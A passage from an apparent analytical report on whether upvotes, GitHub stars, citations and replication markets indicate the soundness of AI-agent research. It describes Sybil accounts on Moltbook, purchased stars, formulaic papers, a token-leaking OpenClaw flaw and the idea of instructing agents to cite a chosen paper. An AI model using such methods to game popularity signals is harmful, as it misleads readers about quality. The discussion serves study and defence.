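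Even a solid correlation of 0.43 would not show that karma measures trustworthiness. An account gains both karma and followers when more agents see it, and Ting and colleagues did not measure whether high-karma agents were more reliable. Their result does suggest that karma could help people find the agents that other agents pay attention to, at least among the more visible agents.

### Upvotes on science posts

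Most of what agents post on Moltbook is not research. For *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, Wieczorek (2026) searched the site in late February for words such as "experiment", "theory" and "paper", and found 357 posts with 2,526 replies. He sorted them into ten groups of topics with a language model and a clustering algorithm, and labelled the groups by hand. He then used regression to estimate how each topic affected the number of comments and upvotes a post received.

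Only the number of comments and a philosophical topic predicted upvotes. Each additional comment was associated with 1.75% more upvotes, and posts on philosophy, such as those about machine consciousness or ethics, received 58% more upvotes than other posts. Posts on science, technology, engineering and mathematics received more than twice as many comments as others, but not clearly more upvotes.

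The data are too sparse to conclude that agents reward musings about their own minds and ignore science. For the scientific and technical posts, the regression's 95% confidence interval runs from 12% fewer upvotes to 121% more, and for philosophy it runs from 9% to 130% more. The two ranges overlap so much that the topics may not differ at all. With ten topics tested at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be roughly 40% if the tests were independent.

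The scientific category also contains some doubtful science. One of its clusters, labelled "cancer research", consists of ten posts and replies whose typical words include "follow" and "upvote". Wieczorek quotes an agent asking readers to upvote a message about paying for cancer trials with profits from cryptocurrency trading. An agent might upvote that message to support cancer research, to comply with the request, or for no particular reason. Wieczorek treated upvotes as a measure of approval and relevance, and did not check whether the posts were correct.

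### Duplicate accounts

The number of upvotes on a post matches the number of judges who endorsed it only if each judge has one account. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration, so anyone could have created millions of accounts with a short script.

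Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many identities to outvote or mislead everyone else. It violates the assumptions of Condorcet's theorem more severely than copying does. If all of an owner's accounts vote alike, 88 upvotes from them reflect one judgment, and even if every registered account voted, there would be at most 17,000 separate judgments. The median post on the site has no upvotes, so 88 would also make a post stand out immediately. Some early readers might then add their own votes, as readers did in the experiments with arbitrary upvotes.

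The voters may not have been AI agents. Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, wrote that the site could not distinguish an agent from "a human with a script" (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could also write to the site's open database as well as read it, so someone could in principle have changed the scores without voting.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms, because 99.99% of the 106,916 accounts they found linked to agents on the social network X had exactly one agent each. But this finding is compatible with Wiz's, because most registered agents never posted and would not appear in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) also describes the link to a human owner as optional. In addition, one person can have several X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 98.8% still had the default picture, and the median number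 of followers was zero. Many may belong to real people who rarely use X, but they would look the same if a few people had created them in bulk.

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, found a large exception in a smaller dataset. Of 11,874 agents, 2,328 were linked to the X account of Moltbook's founder, while no other X account had more than four. *MoltGraph* attributes these agents to maintenance and testing and reports no sign of an attack. Still, a reader who saw these agents' votes next to a post could not have known that they shared an owner.

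Mukherjee and colleagues also looked for coordinated activity, which they defined as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes. They compared posts that had such a burst with similar posts from the same community and period. Posts with a burst had about six times as much engagement in their first five days and appeared about 3.4 times as often in the feeds the researchers sampled. When the researchers excluded the accounts connected with running the site, posts with a burst appeared about twice as often in those feeds.

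These comparisons do not prove that coordination works. The burst counts towards early engagement, so part of the first difference follows by definition. An interesting post may also attract five agents in ten minutes without them coordinating. The difference in feed appearances is more informative, but it could also arise because the posts were more interesting.

Fake votes could still affect what agents write. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that their later posts drifted from the personas in their profiles. Someone with enough accounts might therefore encourage a particular agent to post more, as well as promote a particular post.

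Even when agents belong to different people, their judgments may not be independent, because the agents may run on the same model. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profile, but 89% of those named Claude. These agents may not be typical of the rest.

### ClawdLab and Beach.Science

In *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe two platforms they designed for research agents in response to Moltbook's failures. The stricter one, ClawdLab, organises agents into small laboratories and does not let votes settle a question without evidence.

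Each agent in a laboratory has one of five roles. A scout reviews literature, a research analyst runs analyses, a critic looks for faults and a synthesizer combines the results into a document. A principal investigator sets the plan and may do any of these jobs. The software blocks the other agents from tasks outside their roles. Owners can run each role on a different language model, which could make the agents' errors less alike, but the platform does not appear to require it.

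A piece of work goes through the following steps:

1. An agent proposes a task, and an agent with the right role carries it out and submits the results.
2. Any member of the laboratory may file a critique that lists specific problems. The laboratory must then resolve the critique before a vote can take place.
3. The principal investigator checks the results against the evidence requirements for the task, using outside tools. For a mathematical proof, this might be a proof checker.
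4. The principal investigator opens a vote. At least half of the active members must take part, with at least two votes to approve or reject, and a strict majority decides.

The platform records the requests that agents make to outside tools through its servers, along with the results, and the logs are public. A sceptical reader can therefore do an artifact-aware review, which means comparing the conclusions with the artifacts. Weidener's team describe the vote as confirmation that the work met the evidence requirements, and not as a collective opinion about whether the claim is true. (Some other platforms go further and let a program score the submissions.)

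Weidener and colleagues argue that this makes duplicate accounts harmless. Extra scouts and analysts would only do more work, and even if every member of the laboratory agreed, they could not approve a task unless the principal investigator had checked the evidence and opened the vote. They concede that a dishonest principal investigator could still accept work without evidence, and rely on the public logs to expose it.

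The argument holds against someone who controls only ordinary members and wants to push through unsupported work. It is weaker against someone who wants to block good work, who could use duplicate accounts to vote against it or file repeated critiques. It also fails if the same person controls the principal investigator and most of the voters. The quorum would then be a formality, and protection would depend entirely on outsiders reading the logs. Even an honest principal investigator chooses which tool counts as authoritative, and no tool can settle many research claims.

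No results yet test any of this. When Weidener's team described ClawdLab, only their own agents had used it, and they had no data on its performance over time. Their worked example is a laboratory that studied errors in protein databases. A scout reviewed the literature, and a synthesizer joined, combined two accepted reviews and posted its conclusions within five minutes. The example shows that agents can complete the procedure, but it includes no critic and no check on whether the conclusions were right. A proper test might be to plant known errors in some tasks and count how many get through, with and without duplicate accounts.

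Beach.Science, the second platform, is closer to an open forum. Agents post hypotheses, comment on them and run analyses, and their roles are only suggestions. At the time of the paper it displayed 52 agents, 924 hypotheses and 2,206 comments. Its designers plan to replace karma with a system that scores contributions for qualities such as rigour and novelty, and pays for the computing time of agents that score well. One criterion is usefulness to other agents, measured by engagement and citations, so popularity would still affect the score. Weidener and colleagues had not yet introduced the scoring system, and they describe their claims about Beach.Science as aspirational.

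## GitHub stars on research code and AI tools

GitHub is the site where most open-source programmers publish their code. Each project has a repository, a page that holds its files and their history. Anyone with an account can give the repository a star, and the page displays the total. Users can withdraw a star but cannot give a negative one, so the count does not show how many people tried a program and disliked it.

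Stars matter for research agents because these agents often produce a repository as well as a paper. If the repository contains the code, logs and data, a sceptical reader can review the paper against them, but people can star a repository without opening any of its files.

Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, asked people why they had recently starred one of the 5,000 most popular repositories. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% wanted to find it again later and 36.7% used it or had used it (people could give several reasons). Stars also help people follow a project, because GitHub shows users news about repositories they have starred. Many stars therefore come from people who have not yet run the software.

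Even so, 73% of those who answered a second question said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Researchers rely on stars too. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of projects' rules on AI-written code, started from the 1,000 most starred repositories that met its criteria.

### Suspected fake stars

Merchants sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. Buyers may want to impress investors or employers, or to make malware look trustworthy. To measure this trade, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, built a program called StarScout, which searched a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns:

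- Accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else. StarScout ignored repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, since a real person may also sign up, star one project and never return.
- Groups of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

StarScout flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories. Some of these repositories probably hadn't sought fake stars, because fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. He et al. therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes numbered more than 50 and were most of the new stars in at least one month, and were more than 10% of all stars overall. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

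By January 2025, 90% of these repositories and 57% of the sampled accounts had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of repositories and 4% of accounts in random comparison groups. StarScout also detected 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. These checks suggest that most of the flagged repositories were doing something illegitimate, but they are weaker evidence about the tenth that survived, where a false accusation is most likely. He and colleagues warn that StarScout's evidence alone would not justify punishing anyone.

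Most of the deleted repositories had names suggesting pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and were probably malware in disguise. The researchers labelled 580 of the remaining repositories by hand. The largest group was spam or malware (22.6%), followed by AI projects (16.6%), blockchain projects (13.1%), and tools and applications (12.6%). Many of the AI projects were repositories for academic papers, so the problem extends to research code.

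The suspected fakes amount to only about 1% of all stars in the period. But in July 2024, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a fake-star campaign.

He and colleagues used a regression to test whether buying fake stars brought projects more real ones. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.07% for a 1% increase in fake stars. The figure for fake stars fell to 0.03% in the second month, and after that, earlier fake stars were associated with slightly fewer real ones. This does not prove that fake stars eventually put people off, because maintainers who buy stars may also be worse at running a project.

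*Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) used StarScout in a wider system for detecting abuse on GitHub, but StarScout may be harder to use on recent data. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that in August 2026 the archive StarScout relies on held only about 2% of new GitHub issues (the bug reports and requests that users post). If the archive's record of stars has similar gaps, StarScout would miss most campaigns.

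### Flagged stars on agent frameworks

*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examined 808,042 stars on 15 frameworks for building AI agents. It flagged a star as anomalous if it met at least two of three criteria: the account that gave it was at most seven days old, the account's profile was empty, and the repository received at least 50 stars in the same hour. Three frameworks had more than 5% of their stars flagged.

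| | Langflow | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stars | 146,655 | 182,405 | 19,699 |
| From new accounts | 27% | 3% | 1% |
| From empty profiles | 56% | 28% | 25% |
| In hours with at least 50 stars | 2% | 61% | 23% |
| Flagged as anomalous | 27.7% | 16.8% | 5.9% |

Zhang, Menon and colleagues stress that they detected unusual behaviour, not fraud, and that real enthusiasm can look the same. Their counts for AutoGPT support this warning. If 28% of its stars came from empty profiles and 61% arrived in busy hours, about 17% would meet both conditions by chance, which is almost exactly the share they flagged. The same calculation gives 5.9% for the OpenAI framework. The flags on these two projects are therefore what one would expect if many ordinary users arrived at once.

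Langflow's stars are harder to explain, because more than a quarter came from new accounts, most of them created the same day they gave the star. Empty profiles add little evidence, since people who have just signed up have seldom filled them in. Zhang, Menon and colleagues point out that IBM had announced it would acquire Langflow's parent company, which may have attracted newcomers, but they cannot rule out a coordinated campaign.

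They suggest judging a framework by its number of code contributors per 1,000 stars. Langflow has 4.8 and AutoGPT 9.4, compared with 41.2 for LangChain, a framework that many others build on. A contributor has at least worked with the code, so the ratio is probably a better sign of serious use than stars alone. But Langflow lets people assemble agents visually with little programming, so its users may be less likely to contribute code even if they are satisfied.

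### Added stars and downloads

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether extra stars attract users. They randomly chose 100 of 622 Python packages that had first appeared in the last week of April 2023. People in the researchers' network starred all 100, and 25 of the packages also received 50 purchased stars each. By 21 May, the median package with only the network's stars had gained 19 more stars than the untreated packages, and the median package with both kinds had gained 69 more.

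The added stars had no detectable effect on downloads after one month or at four later checks over the next four months. They also did not attract more real stars, code contributions or reported issues. In a second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times and compared them with 19,102 others. The higher download counts did not lead to further downloads either.

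One explanation is that developers judge packages more carefully than readers judge posts or songs. A bad package can break their own software, and they can look at its documentation and history before installing it. Shen and Sood note that the experiment with random upvotes on a news site also found no herding on IT posts. Another possibility is that hardly anyone saw the stars. The packages were new and obscure, and the treatment was deliberately too small to put them on GitHub's list of trending projects.

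The experiment could also have missed a real effect. Only 25 packages received the larger dose, downloads vary widely between packages, and a commercial campaign may add thousands of stars over months. Someone spreading malware may need only one company to install the package, and no experiment of this size could detect that.

Stars may still be a poor sign of quality despite the null result. Suppose a company posts an impressive video of a new tool, and thousands of viewers star the repository while hundreds install it. The video would raise both stars and downloads before anyone knew how well the tool worked. Adding more stars would not bring more downloads, and neither number would be strong evidence of quality. Similarly, AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, largely because of demonstrations on social media, but the program tended to get stuck in loops that used up its users' paid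 credits. Fewer than 35% of the people who contributed code in its first six months contributed again within a year.

Stars may matter more when an AI agent chooses the package. Shen and Sood warn that these agents often install software with little human oversight, and propose testing them by offering the same choices with different star counts. The agents that picked economics papers were strongly influenced by arbitrary counts, but coding agents may not be. There is some evidence that coding agents' choices need checking even if stars don't influence them. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) studied 117,062 changes to the packages that projects rely on, and found that the agents' changes made security worse overall while the humans' changes improved it.

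### Stars beside other measures of agent software

If stars reflect quality, they should roughly agree with other measures of it. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) scored 50 AI agents on published benchmarks, which test how well an agent completes set tasks, and on adoption, a mixture of stars, package downloads and installations in a code editor. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.05, or practically zero.

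That figure probably understates the agreement. Agents without a published benchmark result received a neutral score of 0.5, and closed products such as OpenAI Codex received an adoption score of zero because their use leaves no public trace. Both rules could hide a real relationship. Among the 35 agents with public repositories, a score that combined benchmarks with the tone of online discussion had a correlation of 0.52 with stars. Gao and colleagues consider this their strongest result. But it does not show how much of the agreement comes from capability, because people who praise a tool online may be the same people who star it. (Their list of agents also wrongly names Anthropic as the provider of OpenClaw, so the underlying data may contain other errors.)

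*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to rate 30 public agent repositories on up to 40 engineering features each, such as whether a run must eventually stop, whether risky actions need approval and whether the program protects passwords. It also lists each repository's stars. The rank correlation between stars and the overall engineering score works out at 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.59. It falls to 0.22 without the four repositories where the judges had too little evidence.

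Star counts were only loosely connected to scores. The repository hermes-agent had the most stars (252,731) and the fifth-highest score, while redamon had the fewest stars (2,990) and the second-highest score. OpenManus had 58,611 stars and one of the five lowest scores.

The comparison is inconclusive because Naik and colleagues have not validated their scores against how often the agents fail, and they did not intend the scores as a ranking. When the judges saw a different selection of files, only 11 of 22 repositories kept the same overall level. Such errors would weaken any correlation, and so would the choice of sample, since even the least starred repository was fairly popular. Stars might separate these projects from abandoned ones with no stars, but they are much less useful for choosing between two agents that each have tens of thousands.

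### OpenClaw's 179,000 stars

OpenClaw, the program behind many of Moltbook's agents, began as a weekend project by the developer Peter Steinberger in November 2025. By about 10 February 2026 it had more than 179,000 stars and 29,600 forks (copies that other users make to modify), according to Weidener and colleagues. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

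Meanwhile, security researchers were finding serious flaws in OpenClaw. One flaw let an attacker take over a user's installation if the user clicked a malicious link. OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from the link without checking it, connected automatically, and sent that server the user's access token, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The developers released a fix on 30 January, two days before the flaw appeared in the official US record, NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). Weidener and colleagues cite a security company's finding that more than 15,200 OpenClaw control panels were reachable from the open internet.

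*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 73 security advisories for OpenClaw by 16 February and 470 by 15 April. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that GitHub had reviewed 629 advisories for OpenClaw by 23 September, the most for any project that year. OpenClaw's stars kept rising, to about 388,000 by late August.

The stars were good evidence that a very large number of accounts had noticed OpenClaw and that many people liked the idea or wanted to try it. Some had presumably used it and found it helpful, but they could do so without knowing how it handled access tokens. Anyone could have looked for the flaw in the public code, but a star did not show that the person who gave it had done so. Stars are also given to a repository rather than to a particular version, so the same total applied to both the vulnerable release and the repaired one.

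The advisories do not prove that OpenClaw was less secure than its rivals. More people look for flaws in a famous project, so an obscure one may have just as many that go unreported. OpenClaw's maintainers were also fixing problems. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email, ...* (2026) confirmed 180 security reports among the project's issues, and 137 of them were already closed. Popularity may have made OpenClaw safer by attracting this scrutiny, although people who installed it in January took the risk before most of the checking was done.

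The maintainers used to trust contributors who had a badge for many accepted changes, until people began copying others' proposed changes to earn one. They now look for screenshots, tests, transcripts of the contributor's work with an AI agent, and an explanation of the thinking behind the change.

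## Citations, replication and papers that cite by machine

A citation takes more effort than a star because the person giving it has to write a paper. That person usually works on a related problem, and universities rely on citation counts when they hire and promote researchers. One might therefore expect sound findings to be cited more often than unsound ones.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* reports that Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, thought citations reflected how useful a source was, not how good it was. Scientists often choose references that help them persuade readers. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) lists other influences on citation counts, such as the title's length, whether it contains a colon, and the size of the author's social network.

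### Citations and replication

In the social sciences, the usual test of a finding is replication, where other researchers repeat the study with new data. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) draws on three projects that repeated experiments from leading psychology journals, two top economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the 80 papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

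By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had received on average 153 more citations than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. That is a large gap for the psychology and economics journals, whose papers typically received between three and ten citations a year, but less so for *Nature* and *Science*, whose papers received around 40.

The gap stayed about as wide after the replication results came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also checked roughly 2,000 later papers that cited the failed findings, and only 12% acknowledged the failure.

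They suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and that interesting results then attract citations. This trade-off could make much-cited papers less reliable within a journal even if interest and soundness were unrelated in research as a whole. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, half of them sound and half of them interesting, with 250 in each combination. If it rejects only the 250 that are neither, half of the interesting papers it publishes are sound, compared with all of the dull ones. On arXiv, where no editor makes this trade-off, a reader would see all 1,000 papers, and the interesting ones would be as likely to be sound as the dull ones. A preprint is therefore not suspicious just because it is much cited.

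The result is also less firm than the paper's title suggests. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, and within psychology alone it was small and not significant. Citations are so unevenly spread that a few famous papers can dominate an average across 40 papers. The projects usually repeated only one result from each paper.

Dougherty and Horne examined 190 replications, mostly in psychology, of which 80 succeeded, and concluded that citation counts did not predict success. After adjusting for the journal's prestige and the number of authors, they estimated that a paper with ten times as many citations had about 1.7 times the odds of replicating, which is the opposite direction from Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's estimate. The 95% interval is from just under 1 to about 3, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a modest positive one. An odds ratio of 1.7 would raise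 a paper's chance of replicating only from 42% to about 56%, and few papers have ten times as many citations as a typical one.

Failed replications may reduce citations more than Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that they received 14% fewer citations than they otherwise would have. The shortfall grew over time. The study had no comparison group of papers that had replicated, so other changes in psychology may explain part of the decline. If the estimate is right, papers still receive most of their expected citations after a public failure to replicate.

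More recent replications cover a wider range of research. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 164 papers from 54 journals, and 49% replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 to 0.10. The work was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, and its data are public, so anyone could repeat Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's comparison on twice as many papers. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, combined SCORE's results and found that measures of whether a finding could be repeated were only weakly correlated with other possible signs of credibility (the median correlation was 0.08).

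Famous findings appear to replicate about as often as ordinary ones. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, report that 16 of 28 classic studies (57%) replicated. The 28 studies had a median of 1,039 citations. With so few studies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to about 70%, a range that includes the 49% in SCORE's broader sample. A high citation count probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that a published finding will replicate.

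### Betting on replications

Researchers have useful opinions about which findings will replicate, but citations don't reflect those opinions. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample, the findings that experts had bet against tended to have more citations.

Those bets took place in prediction markets. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four sets of markets that covered 103 findings. Before the replication results became public, participants traded contracts using tokens they had been given and could exchange for money at the end. Each contract paid one token if a particular finding replicated and nothing if it failed. Someone who thinks a finding has a 30% chance of replicating can expect to profit by selling its contract at 0.60 tokens, which pushes the price down. The price therefore serves as an estimate of the probability that the finding will replicate.

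A program took the other side of every trade and set prices with a logarithmic scoring rule. Under this rule, a trader who moves the price from p to q and holds the contracts until the end receives

b × ln(q/p) if the finding replicates

b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it fails

where b is a constant that sets the size of the stakes. Someone who moves the price from 0.60 to 0.30 gains 0.56b if the finding fails and loses 0.69b if it replicates. On average, this earns 0.18b for a trader who is right that the chance is 30%, but costs 0.19b if the chance is really 60%. The expected gain is highest when q equals the trader's own belief, so traders do best by being honest.

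An author who cites a finding loses nothing if it later fails to replicate, and in the meantime it may support their argument. They can express doubts about the finding in the text, but the citation still adds one to its count. Nor does anyone specify in advance what the author is claiming by citing the finding, or when someone will check that claim.

Gordon and colleagues counted a final price of at least 0.50 as a prediction that the finding would replicate. They also used a survey, taken before trading, in which the traders estimated each finding's chances.

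| Source of the findings | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Two economics journals | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2, a psychology project | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

For the economics findings, the markets did no better than someone who predicted success every time. Across all four projects they clearly did better than that, although they were too optimistic, with an average price of 0.63. The reported correlation between prices and outcomes (0.58) and the spread of prices imply an average price of about 0.75 for findings that replicated and about 0.51 for findings that failed. This means traders were fairly confident about the findings that replicated but, on average, undecided about those that failed.

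The trading may matter less than expected. The average survey answers had a correlation of 0.56 with the outcomes, almost as high as the markets. In both the surveys and the markets, participants judged whether a particular result would recur in a particular test, and they could consult the original paper and the replication plan. Much of the advantage over citations may come from asking people this question directly.

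Later studies found similar or weaker results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts for 3,000 papers in SCORE, 37 of which had a suitable replication. Markets were right 73% of the time, and groups using structured discussion were right 68%. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, either method would rate the first higher about 76% of the time. For the 28 classic studies, the correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey answers. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports a correlation of 0.48 for survey answers, from 26 replications.

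Computer forecasts would be much cheaper but are less reliable so far. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that none of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective. Brian Nosek, the centre's director, told The New York Times (2026) that the methods detected some kind of signal but would need to be far more accurate to be used alone.

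The Center for Open Science then held a public competition in three rounds. In the last round, 15 teams forecast whether 41 claims about health behaviour would replicate, and eight did better than giving every claim a 50% chance. Among the fifth of claims that the teams' models rated highest, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of the fifth rated lowest. The ratings could therefore help someone decide which papers to check first. But the models were overconfident about the claims they rated highest, so a reader should not take their probabilities literally.

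### Formulaic papers and their citations

*Paper mill or paper mine?* describes a research team that became suspicious when citations to one of its own papers suddenly surged. The paper was about Bayesian age-period-cohort models, which researchers use to project future rates of a disease. Many of the new citations came from authors at Chinese institutions who had analysed the Global Burden of Disease database, a public collection of estimates of how many people each disease affects and kills.

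A paper like this needs little original thought. Its author can pick a disease, a country and an age group, download the figures and run a ready-made program that projects them forward. A language model can write the text around the charts. The methods section needs a reference for the projection technique, so the author cites the team's paper. The author can then change the disease or country and produce another paper that cites the same source.

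The team checked 713 papers for details such as software versions and shared code, and compared the figures in 180. It concluded that the surge did not come from one paper mill (a business that sells authorship of mass-produced papers). Many authors seemed to have worked independently with the same resources. These may have included a Guangzhou company's software, which combines AI writing tools with programs for analysing particular health databases. The team could not confirm this, because more than 99% of the authors had not published their code.

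Other public databases have attracted similar papers. The number of publications using CDC WONDER, a US source of public health data, grew from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025, and many have formulaic titles and identical methods.

These citations show that people used the method, or at least ran software that contains it, but not that hundreds of researchers separately considered whether it suited their data. Whoever designed the template may have made that decision for all of them. By the formula for correlated voters, a hundred authors who take a reference from the same template provide as much evidence as one. The cited paper may be sound, but the surge in citations adds almost no evidence that it is.

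Easily produced papers also reduce the value of citations in general. If each paper has 30 references, the CDC WONDER papers contained about 2,600 citations in 2021 and 37,000 in 2025. The 166 papers that Tang and colleagues' system wrote would add another 5,000 if citation databases included them. Readers can correct for an even rise in citations by comparing a paper only with others from the same field and year. But formulaic papers concentrate many of their citations on a few databases, programs and methods, which would still look more important than they are after this correction. Someone promoting a particular paper could also instruct agents to cite it, much as software developers buy stars.

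### References chosen by a language model

Language models sometimes invent references, with a plausible title, the names of real researchers and a real journal. This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to follow up a claim, but it has little direct effect on citation counts because no real paper receives the citation. A program can catch many of them by searching for the title.

A reference to a real paper that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one, because a search will find the paper. The paper also gains a citation from an author who may never have opened it. People have always cited papers they hadn't read, but a language model can fill a whole reference list this way in seconds.

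Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, warn that machine-written text may change what references measure. They describe a test in which ChatGPT-4 rated abstracts from the journal *PLOS ONE*. Papers it rated as novel, engaging and easy to understand tended to have more citations, but its ratings of quality and reliability were barely related to citations. If agents chose references for their novelty and clarity, they might reinforce people's existing habits without favouring sounder work. This is an inference, because the model rated abstracts and did not choose what to cite.

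Agents could also favour much-cited papers simply because they see them more often. A model that writes references from memory has probably seen famous papers many times in its training data, and an agent that searches for references may find the most cited ones first. The agents that chose economics papers had only a weak preference for cited work, so judging papers by their abstracts may not create much bias by itself. But arbitrary popularity counts swayed them strongly, and citation counts in search results could well do the same. Each new paper would then make the leading papers look even more popular to the next agent.

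### What citations are still good for

One advantage of citations over reviewers' scores is that they were easier to predict from a paper's text in tests on papers from OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions and their reviews. A simple model given only the title and abstract outperformed language models acting as reviewers, though it was less consistent than human reviewers.

Part of the reason may be that review scores are erratic. Dougherty and Horne cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two panels judged the same submissions. Its organisers estimated that 60% of decisions were arbitrary, compared with 78% if the panels had decided at random. A citation count combines the choices of many people, so one person's whim has less effect on it.

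Citations can be predictable without being a good measure of soundness. If a model can predict them from a paper's title and abstract alone, without its data or code, they must depend partly on the paper's topic and presentation, which are just as easy to get right in an unsound paper.

A better reason to value citations is that they accumulate over a long period. If dozens of independent groups have applied a method to their own data over several years, they have had many chances to notice if it doesn't work. Citations can also fall once a problem is officially recognized. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy point to evidence that retracted papers lose citations. Readers can reasonably trust a long citation record more for a method than for a finding, because people who cite a finding seldom repeat the study behind it.

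Citations may also help researchers decide what to replicate. The simulations in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* use citations as a measure of scientific interest, and assume that researchers are more likely to try to replicate a finding with more citations. Favoring highly cited findings makes sense even if citations don't indicate soundness, because an error in a paper that many others rely on can do more damage than one in a paper that nobody reads.

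### A paper posted last week

A week after publication, nearly all papers, sound or unsound, have no citations, so a lack of citations at that point has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The count remains uninformative for a long time. In psychology, nearly 40% of articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*.

A forecast can arrive much sooner. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant test. Groups of participants judged 100 claims from papers that had not been peer reviewed, and the researchers compared the forecasts with 29 strong replications. Experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly, and beginners 69%.

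These results look less impressive next to the base rate. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right 66% of the time. A forecast based only on the original studies' p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, was right 76% of the time. The difference between 69% and 76% is only two claims, too few to conclude that p-values predict better than people. But the test gives little reason to think that a crowd can reliably spot bad papers in a new and fast-moving field.

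Markets would also be hard to run for every new paper. The four sets of markets that Gordon and colleagues pooled stayed open for ten days to two weeks, and in the first round on classic studies about 48 people traded on each finding. arXiv receives more than 40,000 papers a month. Organisers could save some effort by replicating a random sample of papers and paying out only on those, since traders who don't know which papers will be chosen still have a reason to be honest about all of them.

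For computational research, someone may be able to rerun the analysis instead of waiting for a forecast. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's analysts precisely reproduced 77% of papers when the original authors had shared both data and code, but only 11% when the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. A successful rerun shows that the reported numbers follow from the data, though not that the finding would hold up in new data. A rerun is possible in the first week if the authors have published their artifacts. An agent can attach a folder of code to every paper it writes, so a reader should check that someone has run it.

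## Human reviewers reading papers written by agents

A peer reviewer can give a verdict within weeks, long before citations arrive, and is supposed to read the paper first. When an agent may have written the paper, people tend to confuse whether the reviewer can tell that an agent wrote it with whether the reviewer can tell that it is unsound. A reviewer might recognise a chatbot's style and still miss a fabricated number, or catch the number without suspecting that an agent wrote the paper.

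### Telling who wrote the text

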